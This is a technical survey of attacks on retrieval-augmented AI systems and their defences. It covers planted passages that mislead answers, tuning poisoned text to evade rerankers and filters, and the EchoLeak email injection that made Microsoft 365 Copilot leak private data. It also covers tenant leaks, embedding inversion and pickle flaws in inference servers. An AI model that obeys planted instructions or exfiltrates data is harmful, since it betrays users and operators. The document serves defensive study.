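A single planted passage determined the answer almost half the time when retrieved with four genuine ones, probably because the genuine passages are only the next most similar texts in the store and some don't contain the answer. If only one of the four states the refund policy, the planted passage competes with only that one. A second planted passage adds 28 percentage points to the success rate and a third adds only 8, so a filter that catches one or two out of five does little to lower the attack's success rate.

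### Has the attack become harder?

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted text per question instead of five. The text says that many sources are out of date and that the latest data confirm the false answer, so it also discredits the genuine passages around it.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, ran this attack on GPT-5-mini, with one planted passage in a store of about 2.68 million. The 921 questions were ones for which the search normally finds a genuine passage with the answer. Korn compared four designs:

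- Plain RAG retrieves ten passages and answers once.
- An agent decides for itself what to search for and when to stop.
- In a debate, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue.
- A recursive system writes code to sift through about 2,600 passages and calls the model on parts of them.

| Design | Correct with nothing planted | Fooled by a plain false passage | Fooled by CorruptRAG |
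|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The last two columns count only questions that the design answered correctly before the attack. The plain false passage also reasonably represents an honest mistake, such as an old refund policy that nobody deleted.

The two conditions explain much of the gap between the attacks. Across all 921 questions, plain RAG retrieved the plain false passage 61.5% of the time and gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases. It almost always retrieved the CorruptRAG passage and gave the false answer in 83.0% of cases. If plain RAG had always retrieved the plain passage, that attack would have succeeded only about 52% of the time, assuming the passage worked equally well on the remaining questions. CorruptRAG's wording accounts for the other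 31 points. Korn also found that wording mattered more than retrieval in three of the four designs.

The recursive system's advantage is harder to explain. It may reason better about conflicting evidence, or it may overlook the planted passage among 2,600 others. Korn's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Many commercial systems also use a *reranker*, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that this weakens older attacks considerably. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% and that of a fluent version of CorruptRAG from 85.0% to 27.2%. They trained the reranker on ordinary questions from the same field, with no examples of attacks, and added the user's question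 to every candidate before reranking so that planted text gained no advantage by copying it. Operators who skip that step may see less benefit.

They then designed an attack against rerankers. The planted text states the false answer in its first sentence, reads like an encyclopedia entry and stays on the subject. This alone brought the success rate to 63.0%. An attacker with a copy of the reranker could also alter about 1% of the characters to improve the text's ranking, which raised the success rate to 72.2%, as high as PoisonedRAG's without a reranker. With one planted text instead of five, the attack still worked for 58.6% of the Natural Questions and 31.6% of questions from MS-MARCO, a collection based on web searches.

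Splitting documents into smaller *chunks* can also disrupt an attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the smallest chunk size, 128, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. An attack that made each chunk persuasive by itself kept 81%. However, the original PoisonedRAG texts are short. If 128 counts words or tokens, most of them would fit in one chunk, so this protection probably applies only to longer documents.

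Some recent success rates were measured on very small document stores. The main test in *ToxicRAG* (2026), a single-document attack, indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With about one genuine passage per question, a planted text has almost no competition.

The 2024 attack therefore succeeds less often now against systems with a reranker, and agents are harder to fool than plain RAG. But attacks designed for current systems still work most of the time against plain RAG, and Korn's results show that one document is enough. GPT-5-mini is more than a year old, so the strongest models of late 2026 may resist these attacks better.

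### Agents that search the web

An attacker cannot predict which searches an agent will choose when it researches a topic online. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this protects the agent less than it seems to, because different searches on a topic keep returning the same few pages. Many of these are Reddit threads or other pages that anyone can add to. Such pages made up 17% to 23% of everything that three open research agents retrieved on 176 questions.

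The researchers altered search results before they reached the agent, leaving the real web untouched. They added as few as 13 words to the summary of one page. The altered summary reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and when it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the attacker's product. Multiplying these rates implies that roughly 22% to 39% of all reports mentioned it. In one example, a report on Mexican food in Austin recommended a restaurant that does not exist and cited the Reddit page whose summary had been altered.

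The researchers could not test OpenAI's and Google's research agents this way, because those companies run the searches on their own servers. But real attempts do occur. After the study received publicity, moderators of a medical supplements forum recognised that someone was targeting the forum and changed their rules.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. In their own experiment, they gave ten agents 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones promoting invented brands. Agents that searched and opened pages themselves recommended the fake brands less often than models that received the pages all at once. But agents got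 worse at recognising false evidence as the planted pages added certificates, ratings and reports that seemed to support one another.

The effect of a single planted page varies widely. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in the SafeSearch study, one unreliable website misled the most vulnerable system in up to 90.5% of cases. Another study in the survey found that agents often reduced a single page's influence by checking other sources, and that attacks worked much better when the attacker had a page in every set of search results. Planted text can also affect what an agent searches for next. *FORGE* (2026) describes an attack that steers an agent's research plan so that later searches start from a false premise.

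### False facts, hidden instructions and refusals

A planted document can do three kinds of damage. One is to supply a false fact, which the system repeats because it is designed to answer from its documents. A false refund policy, for example, can mislead the system without containing any instructions for a prompt injection detector to find.

A document can instead carry a prompt injection, but the search still has to retrieve that document. In Yang and colleagues' test, an instruction to give a particular answer worked 67.2% of the time without a reranker and 2.4% with one, probably because an instruction doesn't read like a passage that answers the question.

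A third type of planted document makes the system refuse to answer, which researchers call *jamming*. The retailer's employee is told only that the assistant cannot help, although the genuine policy is in the document store. A defence that declines to answer whenever passages disagree can cause the same harm, because an attacker then needs only to create a disagreement. Korn's debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with no planted documents, although Korn notes that the original version performed better.

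### EchoLeak

A planted document can also cause a cross-tenant leak. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's messages and files, send private data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for the model.
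2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions, finds private data and writes it into the web address of a link. Willison (2025) notes that a dozen other products had already suffered from this trick.
4. When the employee's software requests that address, the data reach the attacker's server.

Such attacks often depend on someone clicking the link. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs said that this one did not rely on any specific user behaviour. No click is needed when software requests an address automatically, for example to display an image.

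Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the email evaded both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a measure that removed links from replies. The attacker did not need to break into a document store, because the email arrived in the normal way and Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's text made the model use data the outsider had no right to see.

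EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but is not known to have been used to steal data. Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025 and published its advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not need to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

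### Controlling and recording who adds documents

The earliest defence is to limit who can write to the store. If the supplier cannot add documents, neither the wording of its paragraph nor knowing about the rule helps. The supplier would have to take over an approved account or source.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this for web agents. They blocked their attack by discarding every page that users can write to, but this made the reports worse. Public sources are hard to secure in any other way. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A mailbox has to accept messages from strangers, so the rule would not have stopped EchoLeak unless Copilot ignored outside email. A company can limit the loss by keeping suppliers' manuals in a separate store and searching it only for product questions.

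The next defence is a *provenance record*, a record of who added each document and when. The system should take the name from the uploader's login, because an attacker can write anything in a document's author field. Keeping the record does not by itself reduce accuracy. When someone discovers the false refund policy, the retailer can use the record to find and remove everything else from the same source.

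There is little evidence on how well provenance identifies planted documents in advance. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) could separate planted from genuine documents perfectly by source, but only because they had assigned the sources themselves. They draw no conclusion from this result. Three of the four attacks they studied don't specify a source. An attacker who takes over a trusted account would get its reputation too.

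### Filtering suspicious passages

An anomaly filter removes unusual-looking passages from the retrieved results before the model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym found that published tests often make such filters look better than they are. PoisonedRAG puts a copy of the question in every planted text, and a filter can learn to spot the copy. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used planted texts that contained the question, and 12 did not report how many genuine passages the filter removed at the setting used.

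The search still returned 93% of PoisonedRAG's texts after the copied question was deleted from each one, with nothing else changed. The table shows the share of planted passages that each filter missed.

| Filter | Missed, question included | Missed, question deleted | Genuine passages removed, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording (perplexity) | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Near-duplicates | 68% | 99% | 0.9% |
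| RAGuard | 19% | 76% | 6% |
| RAGDefender | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7% | 15% |

TrustRAG performed best here. It groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups, so it can detect five texts that all make the same false claim. A single planted text should be harder to detect. Performance also varies by subject. TrustRAG removed 66.5% of the genuine passages from financial documents. On medical documents, its miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7% when Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted texts with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones.

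Filtering discards genuine passages for every question, even though attackers target very few. If a filter removes 15% of genuine passages, a system that retrieves ten loses one or two of them each time.

When Yang and colleagues measured final answers, the complete TrustRAG system, which also resolves conflicts between passages, reduced their attack's success from 72.2% to 48.0% but increased processing time from about 2 seconds per question to 10. Rewording the question before the search, which takes less processing, reduced success only to 63.8%.

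None of these figures comes from an attack tuned to the particular filter. Kumar and Sahaym tested such an attack against their own filter. The attacker could submit a document up to 500 times, changing words according to whether it got through. Eventually, 97.7% of the planted documents passed.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG limits the influence of any one passage without needing to identify the planted ones. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call the method *isolate-then-aggregate* in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each passage, or small group of passages, without seeing the others, and the system then combines the answers.

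The guarantee is easiest to see for a multiple-choice question with one passage per group. Suppose the attacker plants $k'$ passages. Among the genuine passages that remain, let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $n_2$ the number for the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the leading answer if

$$n_1 - n_2 > k',$$

because $k'$ planted passages can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up. This holds whatever the planted passages say and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

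In the earlier example with five passages, two planted passages leave three genuine ones. If all three agree, the margin is 3, which is more than the 2 planted, so the answer is safe. With three planted, the margin is at most 2 and the guarantee fails. It can also fail with one planted passage. If only one genuine passage contains the refund policy and the others are irrelevant, the margin is 1, and the planted passage is enough for a tie.

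Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and keeps only those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. To prove that an answer is safe, the researchers check every set of keywords that an attacker could cause the system to keep.

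Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one planted passage among ten. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly with nothing planted, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack of the permitted size. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

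Yang and colleagues got a much worse result. RobustRAG reduced the success of their attack only from 72.2% to 69.2% and took about 15 seconds per question. This is consistent with the guarantee, because on average 4.2 of the five retrieved passages were planted, and no vote can outweigh that many. But RobustRAG also did little against the original PoisonedRAG, which averaged only 1.2 planted passages out of five, reducing its success from 34.8% to 28.8%. The system answered just 37.4% of questions correctly with nothing planted, so probably few of the genuine passages contained the answer.

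Isolation also makes it harder to combine facts. If one document says that the shop refunds late deliveries and another defines "late" as more than five days, no single passage answers a question about a parcel that is four days late. Larger groups help, but then each planted passage affects more of the evidence. An operator with provenance records could count one vote per source instead of one per passage, so a supplier could not win the vote by uploading the same claim five times.

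### Marking retrieved text and restricting the output

The system can also mark retrieved text as untrusted and tell the model to treat it with caution. Bi and colleagues tested a similar defence, a cautionary prompt. It made agents check suspicious claims more often, but the extra checking rarely led an agent to drop a fake brand from its answer once it had accepted the brand. An agent that checks a claim against more planted pages may well find that they support it.

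*Cordon-MAS* (2026) goes further than marking by converting each passage into a structured list of claims before any agent acts on it. RobustRAG's model, by contrast, still reads the raw text. The conversion should remove most hidden instructions, but not a false refund policy, because that is already a claim. A later section on agent design covers stricter ways of separating instructions from data.

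The last defence restricts what the answer can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An assistant for email needs the first two, so the third is the easiest to remove. The application can refuse to load images or open links outside a list of approved addresses, though users lose some useful links.

In EchoLeak, Microsoft was already removing links, but the attackers found a form that got through. Blocking network requests in the component that makes them is more reliable, because the block doesn't have to recognise every way of writing a link. The operator also has to check that no approved address forwards requests elsewhere. This defence would not affect a false refund policy, which needs no link.

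## How can a shared document store leak one customer's data to another?

A shared document store leaks when a search returns passages without checking who may read them. A document's text can also leak after its owner deletes it or withdraws access, because copies remain in indexes, summaries, caches and backups.

### Three ways to arrange the store

Suppose 1,000 shops use the support assistant. Its developer can put all their documents in one index with each passage labelled by owner, give each shop its own *namespace* (a section of the index that the software stores and searches separately), or run a separate database for each shop.

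In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured what happens when a search of a single index omits the tenant filter. They created three tenants with 100 documents each and had users of one tenant ask about subjects in another's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the filter was applied.

Giving each shop its own namespace limits how much a single mistake can leak. In Pinecone, a commercial vector store, every read and write applies to a single namespace, so one search cannot cover all the shops. But if the code specifies the wrong namespace, the search still returns another shop's documents. A separate database for each shop can also have its own password, so a program that connects to the wrong database gets an error unless it also uses that database's password.

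| | One index with a filter | Namespace per shop | Database per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing or wrong setting can expose | All 1,000 shops | One shop | One shop |
| Cost for many small shops | Lowest | Low | High |
| A manual that 400 shops may read | Stored once | Stored 400 times, or kept in a common namespace that needs a second search | Stored 400 times, or kept in a common database |
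| Removing a shop | Delete its passages and clean up the index | Drop the namespace | Drop the database |

The cost comparison is based on two vendor guides, one from Mixpeek and Zilliz's *How do you cut multi-tenant vector database cost at scale?* Most tenants are idle at any moment, but each separate database has a fixed overhead even when unused.

The choice can differ by type of document. The worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a filter for ordinary records, a second check after retrieval, and separate namespaces for the most restricted class.

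### Filtering before or after the search

An employee of the furniture retailer asks about refunds for late deliveries, and the assistant is set to retrieve ten passages. All the shops have similar policies, so nine of the ten closest passages belong to other shops.

| | Filter before ranking | Filter after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the search returns | 10 from the retailer | 1 from the retailer, 9 from other shops |
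| Passages that reach the model | 10 | 1 |
| Other shops' passages outside the store | 0 | 9 |

The late filter keeps the nine passages out of the answer, but the store has already sent them to the application. The application may have written them to a log, passed them to a reranker or saved them in a cache of search results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 defences, cites an experiment in which filtering after retrieval exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

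Fetching more passages helps with the missing results but makes the exposure worse. If a share $p$ of the closest matches belongs to the retailer, the system has to fetch about

$$\frac{k}{p} = \frac{10}{0.1} = 100$$

passages to end up with $k = 10$, and 90 of them belong to other shops. The share also shrinks as the store grows. Arceo and Narsing's system fetched five times as many passages as it needed and filtered them afterwards. It found all of the five right passages in a store of 100, but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000.

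They recommend vector stores that apply the filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. Checking the user's identity and permissions added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

An application can have many pieces of code that search the store, and a developer can forget the tenant filter in any of them. *Row-level security* avoids this by having the database add the filter to every query. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated bugs in an application's own filter and found leaks in 0.2% of 1,000 queries, compared with none when the database filtered the rows. The 0.2% depends on which bugs were simulated, so it is weak evidence about real systems. The paper's sample query also still includes the tenant filter, which the developer has to write.

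Even correct row-level security can leak data through response times. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, built a PostgreSQL database of a million patients in which each doctor could see only one clinic. PostgreSQL sometimes finds the rows that match a query before checking whether the user may see them. A doctor who searches for social security numbers in a certain range gets no rows from other clinics, but the reply takes longer if hidden rows matched.

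The doctor can therefore halve the range repeatedly. Finding one number among a billion takes about 30 steps, and if each step is right 99.9% of the time, the whole search succeeds with probability

$$0.999^{30} \approx 97\%.$$

One to four measurements per query type gave that accuracy, even on a busy server. A simpler permission rule that did not look up the doctor's clinic in a second table leaked much less. The attacker also has to run their own range queries. An assistant that only accepts questions and does a similarity search gives them far less control over the query, though letting users filter by date or amount gives some of it back.

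### Failures in real products

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) describes a flaw in ChromaDB, an open-source vector store. Each collection of documents belongs to a tenant and has a unique identifier. The software could find a collection by its identifier alone, so it skipped the tenant check when a request included one. Any logged-in user who had the identifier of another tenant's collection could read, change or delete its documents. The identifiers are normally too long to guess, so an attacker would have to find one, perhaps in a log or a shared link.

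HiddenLayer found the same flaw in ChromaDB's newer server, which is written in Rust. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) adds that an older interface never passed a request's tenant to the permission system, and that operators could not switch this interface off. HiddenLayer first contacted the developers in February 2026 and had no response by 18 May. Its June advisories list the latest releases as affected.

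Tencent's WeKnora, a framework for document assistants, had a tool that let tenants query its database. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-30859* (2026), any tenant could use the tool to read other tenants' private messages and API keys. GCVE's *GHSA-2F4C-VRJQ-RCGV* (2026) traces the leak to a mismatch between the list of tables the tool could query and the list of tables that had a tenant filter. The table of embeddings was among those the tool could query without a tenant filter.

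Tenable reported that Spring AI inserted parts of its pgvector filters into a database command without escaping quotation marks, so a specially written filter could cancel the tenant condition.

All these products had a tenant check, but some requests could bypass it. A test through the usual route would have passed. Testers need two tenants and should try to access each tenant's documents from the other's account, by name and by identifier, through every interface that is still running.

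EchoLeak is still the clearest documented case of a data leak in an enterprise assistant. Copilot was allowed to read the private data that leaked, so a tenant filter would not have stopped it.

### When access ends but copies remain

Suppose the furniture retailer lets a marketing agency read its price list and later ends the contract. The retailer removes the agency from the document's permissions, but the index holds 40 passages from the list, each with a copy of the old permissions. The agency can still retrieve each passage until the system updates that passage's copy. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's record and updating its embedding. If a system copies permissions only once a night, the gap can last a day.

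Checking the current permission record at each search closes this gap for passages, but not for text derived from them. The assistant may have summarised the price list together with a sales report. If $A(d)$ is the set of people who may read document $d$, a safe rule for the summary $s$ is

$$A(s) = A(d_1) \cap A(d_2),$$

so only people who may read both sources may read the summary. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) applies a related rule to what an assistant remembers from conversations. A note from a private chat with Alice stays out of a later chat with Bob, while a note from a group chat with both of them can appear there.

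During a long task, an agent may read the price list an hour before the agency loses access and finish its report an hour afterwards. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that operators should decide explicitly whether to check permission at the start of a task, at each access or at the end. The system should also be able to trace every result that came from an improper access.

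Deleting the price list altogether would involve these steps:

1. Block the document in the permission record, so that searches stop returning it immediately.
2. Use its identifier to list every passage, embedding, summary, saved memory and cached answer that came from it. This works only if the system recorded those links when it made the copies.
3. Delete the passages and embeddings from every index, including duplicates in other namespaces.
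4. Delete the summaries and memories, or write them again without the document.
5. Clear cached answers and search results, and clear any stored KV cache or wait for it to expire.
6. Rebuild the index, or destroy the encryption key for the deleted embeddings.
7. Remove the text from logs, and repeat the deletion whenever someone restores an old backup.
8. Search for a distinctive phrase, then check the files on disk as well.

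Step 6 is necessary because many vector stores only mark an embedding as deleted, without erasing it. They keep embeddings in a graph that links each one to its near neighbours, and removing one would break paths that searches use. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB. The normal interface no longer returned them, but the researchers extracted all 500 embeddings from the files on disk.

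They then tried to turn deleted embeddings back into text. They recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from 98 Wikipedia biographies, but almost nothing from a set of hospital notes, because the recovery model had not learned that kind of text. An attacker needs access to the raw files, which a dishonest administrator or a stolen backup could provide.

Encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. This also makes copies in old backups useless, provided the backups do not contain the key. But an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on disk.

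### Turning embeddings back into text

Companies sometimes treat embeddings as safe to store because they are only numbers. *Embedding inversion* recovers text from them. Given a stolen embedding $e$ and the embedding model $\phi$, the attacker looks for the text whose embedding is closest:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x\ \text{sim}(\phi(x), e).$$

According to *ALGEN* (2025), researchers could already recover more than half of a text's words in 2020, though not their order. The best-known method, Vec2Text, followed in 2023. One trained model guesses the text from its embedding. The attacker then computes the guess's embedding, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. This repeats until the match stops improving. In its best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

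Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same method on newer commercial models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with up to five corrections per text. The table shows how many texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
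| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five GPUs. The health requests may have been easier because many follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". The texts were about as long as a user's question, but passages in a document store are usually much longer, so these rates apply better to saved questions than to documents.

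Other recent methods need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removes the need to train a separate attack for each embedding model, though the attacker must still be able to query that model. *ALGEN* needs only a small leaked sample from the victim's system. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only a collection of embeddings from an unknown model. Its method learns to translate them into the embeddings of a model the attacker has, without any matching pairs. The translations revealed enough to classify documents by subject and infer some private details.

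On medical records, the translated embedding was closest to the right record between 1% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. An attacker may also be able to identify the victim's model first. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified one from a list of candidates by comparing which public documents a search system returned.

A tenant who can only ask questions never sees the embeddings, so inversion requires another failure first, such as a stolen backup or a flaw like WeKnora's. Ordinary disk encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but the running database decrypts it for anyone whose query it accepts. Some schemes keep embeddings encrypted during the search. In one that Liu and colleagues describe, the overlap between recovered and original text fell from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale. Adding random noise is simpler, but *Denoising-Aware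 Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a model to remove the noise. None of these measures stops the assistant from quoting a passage it retrieves normally.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

An attacker who already has a document may want to know whether someone else has it too. Testing for this is called *membership inference*. For example, a competitor with a copy of a confidential supplier offer could test whether the furniture retailer received the same one.

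*Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack that tests whether a shared store contains a particular document. The attacker asks the assistant roughly 30 questions that it can answer only if it has the document. Many correct answers suggest that it does. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks, for less than $0.02 per document. The questions look normal, so filters for suspicious prompts rarely catch them.

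Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* that an attacker with only a paraphrase of a text can infer whether the text is in the store. They tested applications that retrieve worked examples for the prompt. Combining answers from several prompts substantially reduced the leak from their stronger attack.

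A tenant filter stops such tests between tenants, because the competitor's searches never cover the retailer's documents. The risk is greater when one store serves people with different access rights, as when a public website searches internal files. One defence in Liu and colleagues' survey lowered an attacker's accuracy from 70.2% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It also made the system's answers 2.6% less accurate.

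### Why telling the model to withhold a document is not access control

If a developer retrieves every shop's documents and adds an instruction such as "Do not reveal other shops' documents," disclosure is less likely but still possible. A permission check is more reliable because it compares the user's identity with a record, so the result doesn't depend on how the user words the question. With only an instruction, the forbidden text is already in the prompt, and possibly in logs and the KV cache. The model can also leak information while refusing, for example by saying that it cannot discuss the retailer's planned closure.

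Recent tests show that models judge permissions unreliably. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs an authorised request with an unauthorised one. Without information about permissions the two look identical, and models carried out both in 55.2% of pairs. Even with that information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 60.0% of the authorised requests. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that agents often read restricted data before checking whether they were allowed to. A list of what to check first raised their success on such tasks to between 97.2% and 100%. At 97.2%, 10,000 requests would still produce about 280 failures.

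Filtering the model's output is not enough either. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes any sequence of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, which appeared in 64.1% to 89.1% of unfiltered answers. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. An answer can reveal a fact, such as a five-day limit on refunds, without repeating the document's wording. Such a filter suits a publisher whose subscribers may learn from a book but not copy it.

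The permission check therefore has to happen before the model receives the text, and it has to use the identity of the person asking. Agents often search with their own account, which can read everything, and the store then cannot distinguish the furniture retailer's employee from the electronics shop's. The server should pass on the employee's verified identity and run the search itself, because a tampered app could skip the filter. Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 prompt injections designed to extract other tenants' documents. Between 62% and 80% retrieved forbidden passages when the search had no permission check. With the check, none did, because the store applied the same rule regardless of the prompt.

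## How do flaws in serving software and agent frameworks bypass the model?

An attacker who can run code inside the serving program can read every tenant's prompts without manipulating the model, because the program holds them in memory. Cache salts and tenant filters don't prevent this. An intruder gained this level of access at the company NEAR AI in November 2026. Agent frameworks may also load a model's output as a trusted object, carry an attacker's instruction into later sessions, or let one person's text trigger actions with another person's access.

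### Loading data can run code

Programs exchange objects, such as a batch of requests, by turning them into bytes and rebuilding them at the other end. The rebuilding step is called *deserialisation*. A format like JSON can describe only data such as text, numbers and lists, so loading a hostile message produces wrong data at worst. Python's pickle format can also specify which function to call to rebuild the object, and with what inputs. According to Orca Security, a cloud security company, this can be almost any function, including one that runs commands on the machine. The commands run while the message is loading, so checking the result afterwards cannot stop them.

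Pickle lets a developer send any object without defining a format first, and it is harmless if every sender is trustworthy. Inference servers consist of several processes, and developers often used pickle for the messages between them. Those messages were meant to be internal, but some of the ports that received them accepted connections from anywhere.

### SGLang's open ports and model files

For models that accept images, SGLang can run the encoder, which converts an image into numbers the language model can process, separately from the rest of the model. With one transfer option switched on, the receiving side opened a port on all of the machine's network interfaces, required no password and unpickled whatever arrived, so a single message could run code with all the rights of the serving program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10. CVE-2026-3059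 is the same flaw in SGLang's image-generation module.

Neither flaw affected ordinary text-only servers, because an operator has to enable the affected features. Orca found the flaws on 4 February 2026 and had no reply from SGLang's maintainers by the time it published. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, issued its notice on 12 March and later listed version 0.5.10 as the fix.

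CERT/CC had also proposed its own patch. It made the port reachable only from the same machine, which ended remote attacks. It also switched the messages to msgpack, a format that holds only data, but fell back to pickle when a message failed to load. Orca points out that an attacker can still send a pickled message, which fails to load as msgpack and is then loaded with pickle.

Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang's code loaded pickled data, so more flaws of this kind were likely. On 30 July, CERT/CC published six further SGLang flaws, most of which an attacker could exploit without an account. One is in an interface that loads adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. SGLang checks the incoming pickle against a list of forbidden functions, but the list omits some that an attacker can use. A list of permitted functions would be safer, because a missing entry would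 break a feature instead of exposing the server.

Another of the six flaws lets an attacker use model files to attack the server. When SGLang updates a model's weights from certain files, it can fall back to a loading mode that runs pickle instructions. An attacker could publish a model with a malicious weights file and wait for an operator to load it. The attacker never has to contact the server, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections does not help.

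As of 30 July, CERT/CC had been unable to reach the maintainers and knew of no patches. It advised operators to keep the affected interfaces off untrusted networks, disable any interfaces they did not use, and turn off a setting that lets SGLang's processes exchange pickled data. That setting was on by default, although the developers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack.

### How copying spread the fault

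At least one other project had this problem before SGLang. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how the security company Oligo found nearly identical code in several inference engines. Each engine unpickled messages it received through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking who had sent them.

| Project | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON (October 2024) |
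| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the fault the default (May 2025) |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | No fix |

The projects shared the fault because their developers had copied files from one another. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had copied code from both. Fixing the original does not fix the copies, and nobody is responsible for telling the developers who copied it.

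Dates in Orca's account suggest that developers continued the practice despite the warnings. SGLang added its image-generation module, with its open port, on 5 November 2025, six months after vLLM had dealt with the same fault.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so we cannot infer from this figure how many AI servers an attacker could have taken over.

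### The NEAR AI intrusion

NEAR AI sells access to open models that run inside protected hardware. Its *Security Incident Report*, published on 9 November 2026, describes an intruder who used a code-execution flaw in SGLang to take over one inference server and then reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI does not name the flaw, so it may not be one of those above.

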